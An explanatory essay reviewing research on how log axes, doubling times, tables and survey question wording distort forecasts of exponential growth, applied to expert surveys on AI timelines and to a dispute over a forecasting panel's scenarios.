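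Even professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear, according to a 2018 study by Menge and colleagues that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) trace the ecologists' misconceptions to graphs on which both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a graph means that one quantity is proportional to a power of the other, not that it grows exponentially. The study is therefore good evidence that experts misread logarithmic axes, but weaker evidence about charts of a trend over time, where the horizontal axis is normally linear.

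### Why noise matters

Ciccione and colleagues varied the axis and whether participants saw a clean curve or a noisy scatter of points. Some participants then pointed to where the trend would go next, while others gave a number. Both groups underestimated noisy exponential growth, so the bias does not come only from a reluctance to name large numbers.

When the points lay exactly on the curve, people judged its growth well by either method, even though they tended to give round numbers. *La perception des tendances et des courbes* (Dehaene, 2025), a lecture that covers the experiment, attributes the difference to people sometimes mistaking a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, though they recognise an exponential when they see it clearly. This explanation is close to Jones's theory, except that the mistake happens only sometimes and only with noise.

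Exponential growth is easy to confuse with quadratic growth, and the confusion can lead to large forecast errors. Suppose a quantity doubles every period and takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The best-fitting quadratic curve is within 2 of all six points, so a little noise would hide the difference. Three periods after the last point, however, the exponential is at 256 and the quadratic is at about 90. The quadratic takes almost eight periods from that point to reach 256, and about 20 to reach 1,024, which the exponential reaches in five.

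On a logarithmic axis, the first of these curves is straight and the second is not, so readers have a better chance of telling them apart. In the experiment, people underestimated growth less when the axis was logarithmic, when the curve had no noise, or when they knew more mathematics. But Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that people in this experiment overestimated growth when a noiseless exponential appeared on a logarithmic axis. The researchers also used noiseless curves in their own study, which may be one reason why the forecasts in it were too high. Measurements of AI progress are noisy, so underestimation is probably the more likely error in forecasts of it.

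Dehaene recommends drawing the best-fitting exponential curve over the data points and letting people answer by pointing instead of giving a number. As an alternative, he suggests a logarithmic axis with many number labels. Unlike the other suggestions, the fitted curve gives readers a growth rule to assume, which improves their forecasts when growth is exponential and makes them worse when it isn't.

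The lecture also describes a smaller distortion that would affect lines drawn by eye. In noisy scatterplots, people tend to follow the long axis of the cloud of points, while ordinary regression minimises the vertical distances to the line. When the data are rising, the line drawn by eye is therefore steeper. If people do the same on a logarithmic axis, they will infer a slightly shorter doubling time than the regression gives. Outliers pull the line as well. Participants who were not warned about outliers gave them full weight, and those told to ignore them only partly succeeded.

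### Telling curves apart

Before extending a trend as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, a forecaster should check that the trend is straight, because a bend means that the doubling time is changing. Robinson and colleagues tested how well people notice differences in curvature. They showed 311 participants sets of 20 small scatterplots, 19 from the same curve and one from a curve that bent either more or less than that one, and asked them to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

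The curves followed the equation

y = α · e^(βx + ε) + θ

where β controls how fast y grows, ε is random noise, and α and θ stretch and shift the curve. Robinson and colleagues chose α and θ so that every curve ran from about 10 to about 100. Without this step, people could have compared the end points and ignored the shape.

Participants found the odd plot in 47% of the trials with a linear axis and 65% with a logarithmic one. In the hardest comparison for each axis, they succeeded 3.3% of the time with the linear axis and 46.6% with the logarithmic one. When a strongly curved plot appeared among nearly straight ones, the axis made no difference.

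The linear axis was better in one comparison, where people had to pick out a plot with medium curvature from others that were almost straight. The logarithmic axis straightened that plot and bent the others, so people had to find a line among curves, which is harder than finding a curve among lines. This difference favours the logarithmic axis for a trend that used to be exponential and has begun to slow, because the change appears as a bend in a straight line.

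Robinson and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, and their participants could compare 20 plots side by side, whereas a forecaster usually has only one chart. The result makes it plausible that a logarithmic axis helps people notice a change in the growth rate, but it does not show how they would use that information.

### When the answer is a date

None of these experiments asked people when a quantity would reach a threshold, so their results may not apply to timeline forecasts. Most of the difficulty with logarithmic axes comes from converting a position into a number, but people forecasting a date read it off the horizontal axis, where time is normally linear.

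The forecaster still has to find the threshold on the vertical axis. The worst mistake that comes from treating the space between 10 and 100 as linear is to put 39 where 21 belongs. The trend line then appears to reach the threshold too early by

log₂(39 / 21) ≈ 0.9 doublings

If the quantity doubles every six months, the forecast is about five months too early. This kind of misreading can't cause a larger error, however far away the threshold is, as long as the forecaster has the right pair of labels. A line across the chart at the threshold would remove the error. But on a linear axis, someone who mistakes an exponential for a quadratic makes an error that grows with the distance to the threshold, as in the example of the six points.

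So a logarithmic axis probably helps more with dates than the experiments on numerical forecasts suggest. This is an inference from the kinds of mistakes people make, and it applies only while growth stays roughly exponential. If the growth rate is falling, a straight line on a logarithmic axis reaches the threshold too early, and the error does increase the further away the threshold is.

The most useful change to the chart itself may be simply to move the vertical axis of a logarithmic chart to the right-hand side and extend the horizontal axis to cover the forecast period. This lets people follow the trend across the empty space to the numbers. In *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers* (Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka, 2025), people made more accurate forecasts with this chart than with a linear or ordinary logarithmic one, whatever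 their graph literacy, and were more confident in their forecasts.

People still had trouble reading values from the modified chart. In a second experiment, Engler and colleagues varied the small tick marks and the position of the correct answer. People did worst when the answer lay midway between two labels, and the tick marks did not help. Eye-movement recordings suggested that people looked at the marks but could not turn the position into a number. Unnumbered tick marks therefore seem to be a poor substitute for the dense labels that Dehaene recommends and that the Vilnius students had on their second chart.

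The longer horizontal axis has another advantage for date questions, because the possible answers are already on the chart. Engler and colleagues did not test it with such questions. They also changed two features at once, so their comparison cannot show whether the longer axis or the position of the numbers had the larger effect.

### When forecasters enter their answer on a logarithmic scale

Some forecasting websites have people enter their answers on a logarithmic scale, which can distort forecasts in a different way from the axis of a chart. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, studied 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made on the website Metaculus in 2022. For most questions, forecasters gave a full probability distribution by moving sliders under a bell-shaped curve. The scale under the curve was logarithmic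 for the number of mpox cases in Europe, the United States and Canada, and linear for the number of affected countries and American states.

Suppose a forecaster centres a symmetric curve on 200 cases and gives it an 80% range from 50 to 800. The range looks balanced on the screen, because both ends are a factor of 4 from the centre. In cases, however, the lower end is 150 away and the upper end 600. With the logistic curve that Metaculus uses, and leaving aside the limits of the scale, the probabilities are as follows:

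| Number of cases | Probability | Average probability per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 to 100 | 15% | 30% |
| 100 to 200 | 25% | 25% |
| 200 to 400 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 400 to 800 | 15% | 3.8% |
| Over 800 | 10% | spread over a long tail |

The forecaster gives equal probability to the steps from 100 to 200 and from 200 to 400, which have the same width on the screen. But the second step contains twice as many values, so each is half as likely. Measured in cases, the peak of the distribution moves down to about 78 while the median stays at 200, and the long tail pulls the mean up to about 430. This is very different from the forecast intended by someone who meant "probably around 200, give or take".

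The combined mpox forecasts showed signs of this problem. A week before the question about Canada closed, the country had reported 260 cases, and the total could fall only through corrections to the data. The combined distribution still gave a 10% chance of 38 cases or fewer. The scale is probably not the only cause, since Metaculus did not let forecasters give any outcome a probability of zero. One forecaster complained that about 35% of the community's probability was on impossible numbers.

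Forecasts on the logarithmic scale nevertheless scored somewhat better than those on the linear scale when both were measured against a simple model that assumed no trend. Most individual forecasters had underestimated the outbreak, but the long upper tail of the logarithmic forecasts put some probability on the large numbers that occurred. McAndrew and colleagues say the scale "saved" these forecasts, though it may have misrepresented what people believed.

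The comparison can't establish that the logarithmic scale improved the scores. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and Metaculus staff chose the scale for each question. The logarithmic questions were all about case counts and the linear ones about numbers of places, and these two kinds of question differ in many other ways. McAndrew and colleagues call for an experiment that randomly assigns the same question to both scales. They also recommend that forecasters set the range of possible outcomes before choosing the shape of their forecast.

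The same arithmetic would apply to a timeline question that uses a logarithmic scale for the number of years from now. A forecaster might centre a symmetric curve on four years, with an 80% range from one year to 16. The median would be four years, as intended, but the most likely moment would be about 19 months away.

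## What changes when the same growth is stated or drawn in another way?

Besides choosing the axis, a presenter can express growth as a percentage or a doubling time, as a rising quantity or its falling inverse, and in a graph, a table or a sentence. Researchers can also ask people for an amount or a date. Participants had to give dates in two of the experiments on these choices, but in none of the experiments on axes.

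### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, randomly divided 459 students at Swiss universities into four groups and asked them about an imaginary epidemic that starts with 974 cases. Two groups received the daily growth rate, and the other two received the doubling time. In each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases. None of the students were studying science or engineering, and the researchers asked them not to use calculators.

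The table gives the median answers, with the correct ones in brackets, and the share of students who underestimated the growth by giving too few cases or too many days.

| Information and question | Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | Share too low | Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | Share too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, cases after 30 days | 15,000 (999,253) | 90% | 5,000 (12,923) | 65% |
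| Doubling time, cases after 30 days | 256,000 (997,376) | 67% | 15,000 (13,105) | 41% |
| Growth rate, days to a million | 30 (30.0) | 42% | 90 (80.5) | 54% |
| Doubling time, days to a million | 30 (30.0) | 21% | 80 (80.0) | 28% |

An error in cases looks much larger than the same error in days, so Schonger and Sele compare the shares of people who underestimated growth on each question, not the medians. The comparison is cleanest for fast growth, because both questions are about the same point on the same curve, a million cases on day 30. Anyone who imagines a curve that is too low on day 30 should also expect it to reach a million too late. But when growth was stated as a rate, 90% of the group asked for cases gave too few, and only 42% of the group asked for days gave too many. People evidently estimate differently when asked for a date, rather than picturing the same curve and reading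 it in the other direction.

The shares include only answers that were too high, so a student who answered "ten days" doesn't count as biased. In the doubling-time group, the median was 30 days and 21% of answers were above it, so at least 29% must have answered exactly 30. In the growth-rate group, the same reasoning shows only that at least 8% gave the correct answer. Its median may therefore be correct largely because high and low errors cancelled out.

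For slow growth, the date question covered 80 days of the curve instead of 30. The share of biased students was still 11 to 13 percentage points lower than for the question about cases, although when students were given the growth rate, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

Most students knew that people underestimate exponential growth, but they still underestimated it themselves. In the groups that estimated cases, 83% of those given the growth rate and 91% of those given the doubling time expected most other participants to answer too low.

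### Counting doublings

With a growth rate of 26%, the exact answer requires multiplying 974 by 1.26 thirty times. With a doubling time of three days, a student can instead start from about 1,000 and double it ten times, counting 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to 1,024,000. In the date question, the million is given, so the student also knows when to stop and can work out that ten doublings of three days take 30 days.

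The method works less well when people have to keep track of the steps themselves. Doubling 1,000 eight times instead of ten gives 256,000 cases, which was the median answer. The published answers don't show whether students lost count or distrusted the larger, correct result. Either way, leaving out two doublings reduces the number of cases to a quarter of the correct figure, while miscounting by two steps changes a date by only six days.

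Another problem arises when the forecast period doesn't contain a whole number of doublings. At one doubling every 8 days, 30 days contain 3.75 doublings. Rounding up to four gives 15,584 cases, close to the median answer of 15,000. A 26-day period would contain 3.25 doublings, and rounding down to three would give 7,792 cases instead of 9,266. The low share of underestimates for slow growth may therefore depend partly on the 30-day period that Schonger and Sele chose.

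The advantage of doubling times nearly disappeared when students had to compare two growth rates. Schonger and Sele asked how many cases the country would avoid in 30 days if it slowed the epidemic from the fast rate to the slow one. The correct answer is about 985,000, almost all the cases that would occur at the fast rate. With growth rates, the median answer was 8,600 and 94% of students answered too low. With doubling times, the median was 82,000 and 87% answered too low.

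In their later paper, Schonger and Sele compared these answers with each student's own forecasts for fast and slow growth. In a regression, the answers of students who saw the question about avoided cases first came to 37% of the difference between their own forecasts with growth rates, and 14% with doubling times. Among students who made the two forecasts first, the figures were 69% and 81%. So people don't seem to work out both paths and subtract unless they have just forecast both.

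Asking about time also removed most of this difficulty. Slowing the epidemic delays the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median answer was 60 days when participants were given growth rates and 50 when they were given doubling times. A forecaster judging how much a slowdown would affect AI timelines should probably estimate the delay directly, instead of the difference in capability on some future date. This is an inference from answers about an epidemic with known growth rates.

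### Falling series

A growing quantity often has an inverse that shrinks. As a population grows, the land per person falls, and as prices rise, a dollar buys less petrol. Timmers and Wagenaar thought that people would extend the falling version more accurately. For example, an index that falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years will fall to about 3 in the next five. Most people find that easier to believe than a rise from 148 to 22,026, although the rate of change is the same.

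Researchers gave 35 students in Utrecht 21 falling series of numbers. One group predicted the value five years later. The median student's β, the share of the exponent that a person takes into account, was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.20 for rising series in a 1975 study. If a series shrinks by 45% a year, the middle set of fitted values puts the median student's five-year forecast at 1.9 times the correct value. For the equivalent rising series, a person with a β of 0.20 would forecast one-eleventh of the correct value. But the least accurate quarter of students gained little from the falling series, and no group in this experiment saw rising series, so the comparison is with different students from the earlier study.

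The other group had to say in what year the series would fall to a given level. The correct answer was always 1980, five years after the last data point. Timmers and Wagenaar grouped the series by the size of the starting number, and the upper-quartile answers for the three sizes were 1980, 1982 and 1982, so about three quarters of the answers were no more than two years late. For the series that shrinks by 45% a year, the formula fitted to the weaker students in the first group would have given a date between 1987 and 1989.

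This fits the Swiss finding that people do better with dates than with amounts. But the experiment can't show that the students judged the rate of decline correctly, because the right answer was always 1980. A student could have written that every time and scored perfectly without looking at the numbers.

Timmers and Wagenaar used a different task for graphs. They showed 27 students the first part of two curves, one rising and one falling, and asked which would reach the edge of the chart first. Both curves always reached it at the same time, but in 67% of the 1,944 comparisons, students chose the curve that started steep and then flattened over the one that started flat and then steepened, regardless of which was rising. The preference was strong for sharply bent curves and absent for the straightest ones.

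People seem to expect an accelerating trend to reach a given level later than it will, mainly because its steepest part is still to come. An exponential decline changes most at the beginning, where the reader can see it. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth and decline are both straight lines, so showing one instead of the other should make little difference.

### A graph, a table or a sentence

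In the 1975 experiment, people's forecasts captured more of the growth when they saw numbers than when they saw a graph. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, found something similar in three online studies with 1,565 participants. Participants read a news article that gave the total confirmed US cases on five dates, either in a line graph, a table or the text, and then forecast the total for three, six and nine days later.

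The first study used data up to 27 March 2020, when cases had multiplied fivefold in a week. The second used data up to 7 April, when growth had slowed. The table compares the average nine-day forecasts with the actual totals and with two simple extrapolations from the last two data points.

| | Total on 5 April | Total on 16 April |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 341,000 | 678,000 |
| Forecast from the graph | 263,000 | 807,000 |
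| Forecast from the text | 278,000 | 796,000 |
| Forecast from the table | 281,000 | 718,000 |
| Continuing the last daily increase | 197,000 | 662,000 |
| Continuing the last growth factor | 769,000 | 976,000 |

People who saw the table made the most accurate forecasts both times, once forecasting higher than the graph group and once lower. But accuracy was measured against the actual epidemic, whose growth was slowing. In April, the table group's forecasts were closer to the actual total and further from constant exponential growth. The result is therefore better evidence that tables help people forecast a real epidemic than that they reduce exponential growth bias.

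It is also unclear why tables helped. Fansher and colleagues suggest that people may notice that each number is about one digit longer than the last and continue the pattern. That could explain the higher forecasts in March, but not the lower ones in April. People who read the numbers in the text did about as well as the table group in March but about as badly as the graph group in April, so the explanation isn't simply that numbers work better than pictures.

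In the third study, Fansher and colleagues presented both sets of data as coming from a hypothetical country. People again forecast too few cases from the March data and too many from the April data, and those shown tables were again more accurate. The difference between the first two studies therefore probably did not come from people learning about the epidemic in the meantime.

The advantage of tables was modest. In the first study, Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of 1,198 participants for giving impossible forecasts, such as a future total below the current one. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The researchers also changed their planned analysis and call the results of the first two studies exploratory, though the third study replicated the main finding.

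They also conclude that graphs make people overconfident. In the first two studies, the graph group was more confident than the table group by 3.6 and 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the third, graphs made people more confident only with the April data, and people who saw the March data were more confident with tables. The evidence on confidence is therefore weaker than the evidence on accuracy.

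Tables are better for only some kinds of forecast. Fansher and colleagues cite a 1984 review of various tasks in which 12 studies favoured tables, seven favoured graphs and ten found no difference. Other research they cite found graphs better for series with a trend, but most of it used linear trends. Practice may also matter, since people who took part in both of the first two studies improved more than newcomers, especially with graphs.

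### Fewer points and smoother lines

The number of measurements shown also affects forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers showed students three, five or seven points from a series that rises from 3 to 148. The three points were 3, 20 and 148. The straight-line fits they report give a typical forecast of about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. The correct answer was about 8,100, so showing fewer points helped a little.

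But the students did not understand the growth any better. By the same fits, students who saw three points multiplied the last number by about 5.3 in the slowest series and 4.2 in the fastest, and those who saw seven points multiplied it by 2.1 and 2.3. The correct multipliers were 55 for the slowest series and 602 for the fastest. All the test series grew so fast that larger forecasts were more accurate. If people who saw three points also multiplied by about five when growth was slower, their forecasts would be too high whenever the quantity grew less than fivefold.

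Drawing a smooth line through noisy data might help people forecast, since Ciccione and colleagues found that people judge clean exponential curves well but underestimate noisy ones. During the COVID-19 epidemic, many newspapers drew a line for the average of the last seven days over bars for the daily cases. In *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023) showed 999 people real COVID-19 data with bars, a line or both, and asked them to draw how the data would continue.

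The share of trials in which people saw an upward or downward trend was 9 percentage points higher when the line was present. The line had no clear effect on how steeply they extended the data. Their drawings agreed with each other somewhat more when they saw the line, at least partly because they all continued it from the same height. People who saw only bars had to draw their own trend line first, so their forecasts could differ because they started at different heights, even if they agreed about the direction. Stein and colleagues also excluded drawings that people weren't confident in, which may have hidden some of the disagreement.

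A smoothed line can also give people new patterns to copy. On one 360-day chart, people who saw the line tended to add another peak after the latest one, as if the earlier waves would repeat, though they couldn't have known that from the data.

Stein and colleagues did not score the forecasts because they think the task has no right answer. But they point out that a seven-day backward average lags behind the data. With steady linear growth, the lag is three days, because the middle of the seven-day window is three days ago. If cases double every three days, the lag is about two and a half days. Someone who extends the smoothed line correctly will therefore predict that the raw count reaches a threshold later than it actually does. The error equals the lag, however far away the threshold is. A longer averaging window would increase the lag.

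### Which changes made people respond to the growth?

A forecast can move closer to the correct value just because people name larger numbers. A better test is whether they also distinguish correctly between fast and slow growth. Four of the experiments allow this test, and the table compares typical answers for faster and slower growth within three of them. For Schonger and Sele, the ratio is the larger answer divided by the smaller one. For the other two, it is the forecast growth over the period in the faster series divided by that in the slower one.

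| Presentation | Ratio in people's answers | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, number of cases | 3 | 77 |
| Doubling time, number of cases | 17 | 76 |
| Growth rate, days to a million | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Doubling time, days to a million | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Graph (Fansher and colleagues) | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Table (Fansher and colleagues) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Seven data points (Wagenaar and Timmers) | 1.1 | 11 |
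| Three data points (Wagenaar and Timmers) | 0.8 | 11 |

People responded much more to the speed of growth when they were given doubling times, though still far too little when they estimated cases. When they estimated dates, they were close to the correct ratio even if they knew only the growth rate. Tables brought a smaller improvement. Falling series also seem to bring a real improvement, since β was higher for most students who predicted values, but the group that gave dates can't be tested this way.

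Reducing the number of points raised forecasts but did not make people distinguish between faster and slower growth, so the improvement depended on the series in the experiment. Smoothing changed whether people saw a trend, but there was no correct answer, so we cannot tell whether it helped.

For AI timelines, these results favour stating the trend as a doubling time and asking when it will reach a given level. But Schonger and Sele told their students how fast the epidemic would double, while someone forecasting from an AI chart has to decide which doubling time to use and whether it will last.

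## Does the wording of the question move the date?

Surveys of AI researchers use two forms of timeline question. A fixed-years question gives dates and asks for the probability that the milestone will arrive by each. A fixed-probabilities question gives probabilities and asks for the matching dates. A forecaster who has settled on a growth rate, and on how far to trust it, should give matching answers to both, but researchers asked for probabilities have repeatedly put advanced AI much later than those asked for dates.

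### One belief, two sets of answers

Suppose someone thinks that a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any year, as long as it hasn't arrived yet, and gives it even odds of arriving within 20 years. The probability that it arrives within t years is then

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the median wait, here 20 years. A fixed-years question gives t and asks for P. A fixed-probabilities question gives P, and the same equation solved for t provides the answer:

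t = −m · log₂(1 − P)

| Fixed-years question | Answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely within 10 years? | 29% | When does the chance reach 10%? | In 3 years |
| How likely within 20 years? | 50% | When does the chance reach 50%? | In 20 years |
| How likely within 50 years? | 82% | When does the chance reach 90%? | In 66 years |

All six answers lie on one curve, so either set is enough to reconstruct it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) did this with real answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitting a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves that includes the one above) to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Their combined forecast from 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. With a median wait of 24 years, the simple formula comes close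 to this, reaching 10% after 3.6 years.

### How far apart the answers were

The 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Half were randomly assigned fixed-years questions throughout, and the other half fixed-probabilities questions. The fixed-probabilities group's forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task reached 50% after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-years group.

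Counted from 2023, those answers are 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two groups equal weight. If their beliefs follow the formula above, with medians of 17 and 34 years, the average of the two curves reaches 50% after 23.6 years, or in about 2047.

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked 289 researchers about a slightly easier milestone, at which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The fixed-probabilities form made the forecast wait 57% shorter, so a wait of 40 years under the fixed-years form would become about 17. When Zhang and colleagues analysed personal characteristics and features of the survey together, only the form of the question significantly predicted the forecast. Grace and colleagues report that fixed-years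 questions also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The 17-year gap in 2023 is larger than the change that attracted attention that year, when the combined date moved 13 years closer. Comparing a survey that uses one form with a later survey that uses the other could therefore create a false trend or hide a real one. The change between 2022 and 2023 is not just an effect of wording, because even the fixed-years group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years that both groups together gave in 2022.

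Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts. They asked about 39 specific tasks in both forms, and the combined forecasts gave all but four of them at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. As those dates pass, researchers could compare the two groups' accuracy, at least on near-term forecasts.

### Why a modest change in probability can double the wait

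The two forms look less contradictory in probabilities than in dates. The table uses the formula to show what each group's median wait implies.

| | Median wait of 17 years | Median wait of 34 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 33% | 18% | 15 points |
| Chance within 20 years | 56% | 33% | 22 points |
| Chance within 50 years | 87% | 64% | 23 points |

Few people know their own probability for AI in 20 years to within 20 percentage points. An error that large is enough to double or halve the number of years until AI that a researcher calculates from their answer.

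Calculating a median also takes more inference when the question fixes the years. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the 50% date directly. If someone instead answers 10%, 20% and 40% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years, their median has to be extrapolated, and the formula puts it at around 65 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgement calls.

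None of this explains why the fixed-years answers are consistently later. The years in the question may lead people to think a 50-year wait is normal, or people may be reluctant to give a high probability to something so dramatic. To test the first idea, researchers could ask one group about 5, 10 and 20 years from now and another about 20, 50 and 100.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

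A larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues changed the milestone. They asked 1,714 of the researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what is feasible, not what society adopts. The combined 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

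The same pattern appeared in the next survey. The research group AI Impacts, which runs the series, surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 50% dates of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). About 10% of the 19,874 invitations received a response, and the answers were more than 18 months old when published.

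| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap | Wait for occupations divided by wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations has almost halved in years, but only because both dates are now fewer years away. Researchers still put the automation of all occupations about four times as far away as the automation of all tasks. The ratio was roughly the same for the dates to which they gave a 10% chance in 2023, which were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. If they expected occupations to follow tasks after a fixed delay, the gap in years would be about the same at 10% as at 50%.

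### How much of that gap is framing?

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The occupations date should then be no later than the tasks date, so the gap between the answers is wrong in direction as well as size. Grace and colleagues say the gap seems to be a framing effect insofar as the two questions describe the same event. They also list several differences between the questions, some more convincing than others.

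Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so expecting a war or a ban could justify a later date for occupations. But disruption would have to be implausibly likely to explain the difference by itself. With a median wait of 24 years, the formula gives machines a 33% chance of doing every task by 2037, while the forecast for occupations was 10%. Disruption would therefore have to prevent about 70% of the cases in which researchers otherwise expected machines to reach that point by 2037.

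The survey provides some evidence against the idea that people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Grace and colleagues asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Surgeons and nurses need their hands, but most of the leading answers were not manual jobs.

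Before giving a forecast for all occupations, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then searched for the occupation that would be hardest to automate. The tasks question involved no such exercise. Thinking about a hard case, such as mathematicians, may well lead a person to add decades to the forecast. People may also have imagined employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

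The forecasts for individual tasks are much closer to the date from the question about tasks. The latest of the 39 was 27 years, for solving long-standing mathematical problems, which is far short of 93 years. The forecast for installing the electrical wiring in a new home was 17 years. But 39 tasks are a small part of human work, and a job may require judgement or responsibility that no list of tasks captures, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in what people expect.

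Framing probably explains most of the gap between the two headline dates, if framing includes the order of the questions and misunderstandings of them. No experiment has separated these causes, though one could easily give half of the occupations group the instruction about disruption, or leave out the step where respondents look for the hardest job to automate. Adamczewski instead treats the answers as evidence about a single event and pools them. In his analysis, the median expert gives the automation of all tasks or occupations a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than either headline date, but we can't tell from the pooled answers which group understood its question as intended.

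### A survey in which the two forms agreed

The gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions doesn't always appear. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. The table shows the median answers.

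| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that such a system already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Date at which the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Date at which the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Date at which the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the medians of those curves. They found no significant difference between the two forms (p = 0.882).

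For later dates, however, the answers conflict. Researchers who were given dates and asked for probabilities gave a 70% chance by 2100, while those who were given probabilities and asked for dates expected a 90% chance by the same year. The public gave 60% by 2100 when given dates and 90% by 2075 when given probabilities.

This is probably due in large part to the fixed-probabilities form having no way to answer "never". Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that it may have made the form's forecasts too early. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Someone with that view can't think it more than 75% likely by any date, so they have no correct answer when the form asks for the date at which the probability reaches 90%, but the form required one. Anyone who thinks "never" is more likely than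 not has the same problem with the 50% date.

The middle of the curves agreed here but not in the surveys of AI progress, and the reason is unclear. It may matter that the dates here ran to 2100 instead of stopping after 50 years, or that most people probably had no forecast of machine consciousness in mind before they saw the question.

The choice of average mattered more than the form of the question. Among researchers who gave a date for a 50% chance, the median answer was 2050 and the mean was 2101, because a few people named dates centuries away.

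### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

The largest wording effect in this literature is on a probability, not a date. A survey on existential risk, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, asked about human extinction by 2100 in two ways. When people gave a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave odds of one in some number, and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

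The comparison changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. On a percentage scale, people who mean "very unlikely" tend to write a small whole number, and even 1% is far higher than the odds of a lightning strike. The examples may also have pulled answers down towards the rare events they described, so the low figure isn't necessarily what people believed.

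One of the people who wrote the institute's report on its expert panel replied that the result shows how hard it is to measure very low probabilities, which is a different problem from how a question is phrased. In timeline forecasts, a date with a 50% chance lies in the middle of the probability scale, where nothing suggests errors of this size. The risk is greater for a fixed-years question about the near future. For example, the 1% and 5% that people gave for subjective experience in AI systems in 2024 may just have meant "almost certainly not".

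### The dispute over three scenarios

The same forum post is mainly about a question the institute put to its expert panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, which the institute launched in June 2025. The panelists read three scenarios for the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of AI progress.

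Even the slow scenario includes considerable progress, with AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced human around eight hours, make songs that listeners rate as highly as those from a major record label, and run household robots that load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, leaving about half for moderate.

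The critic's first objection is that no scenario described stagnation or small improvements. If the lowest option already assumes substantial progress, people may take it as a baseline and raise their own expectations. The critic later added that Metaculus forecasters expected comparable household robots only in mid-2032, after the date in the slow scenario.

In the exchange below the post, the report's co-author replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. The co-author also said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some people, the co-author added, thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, so readers can disagree about whether a description is ambitious or out of date.

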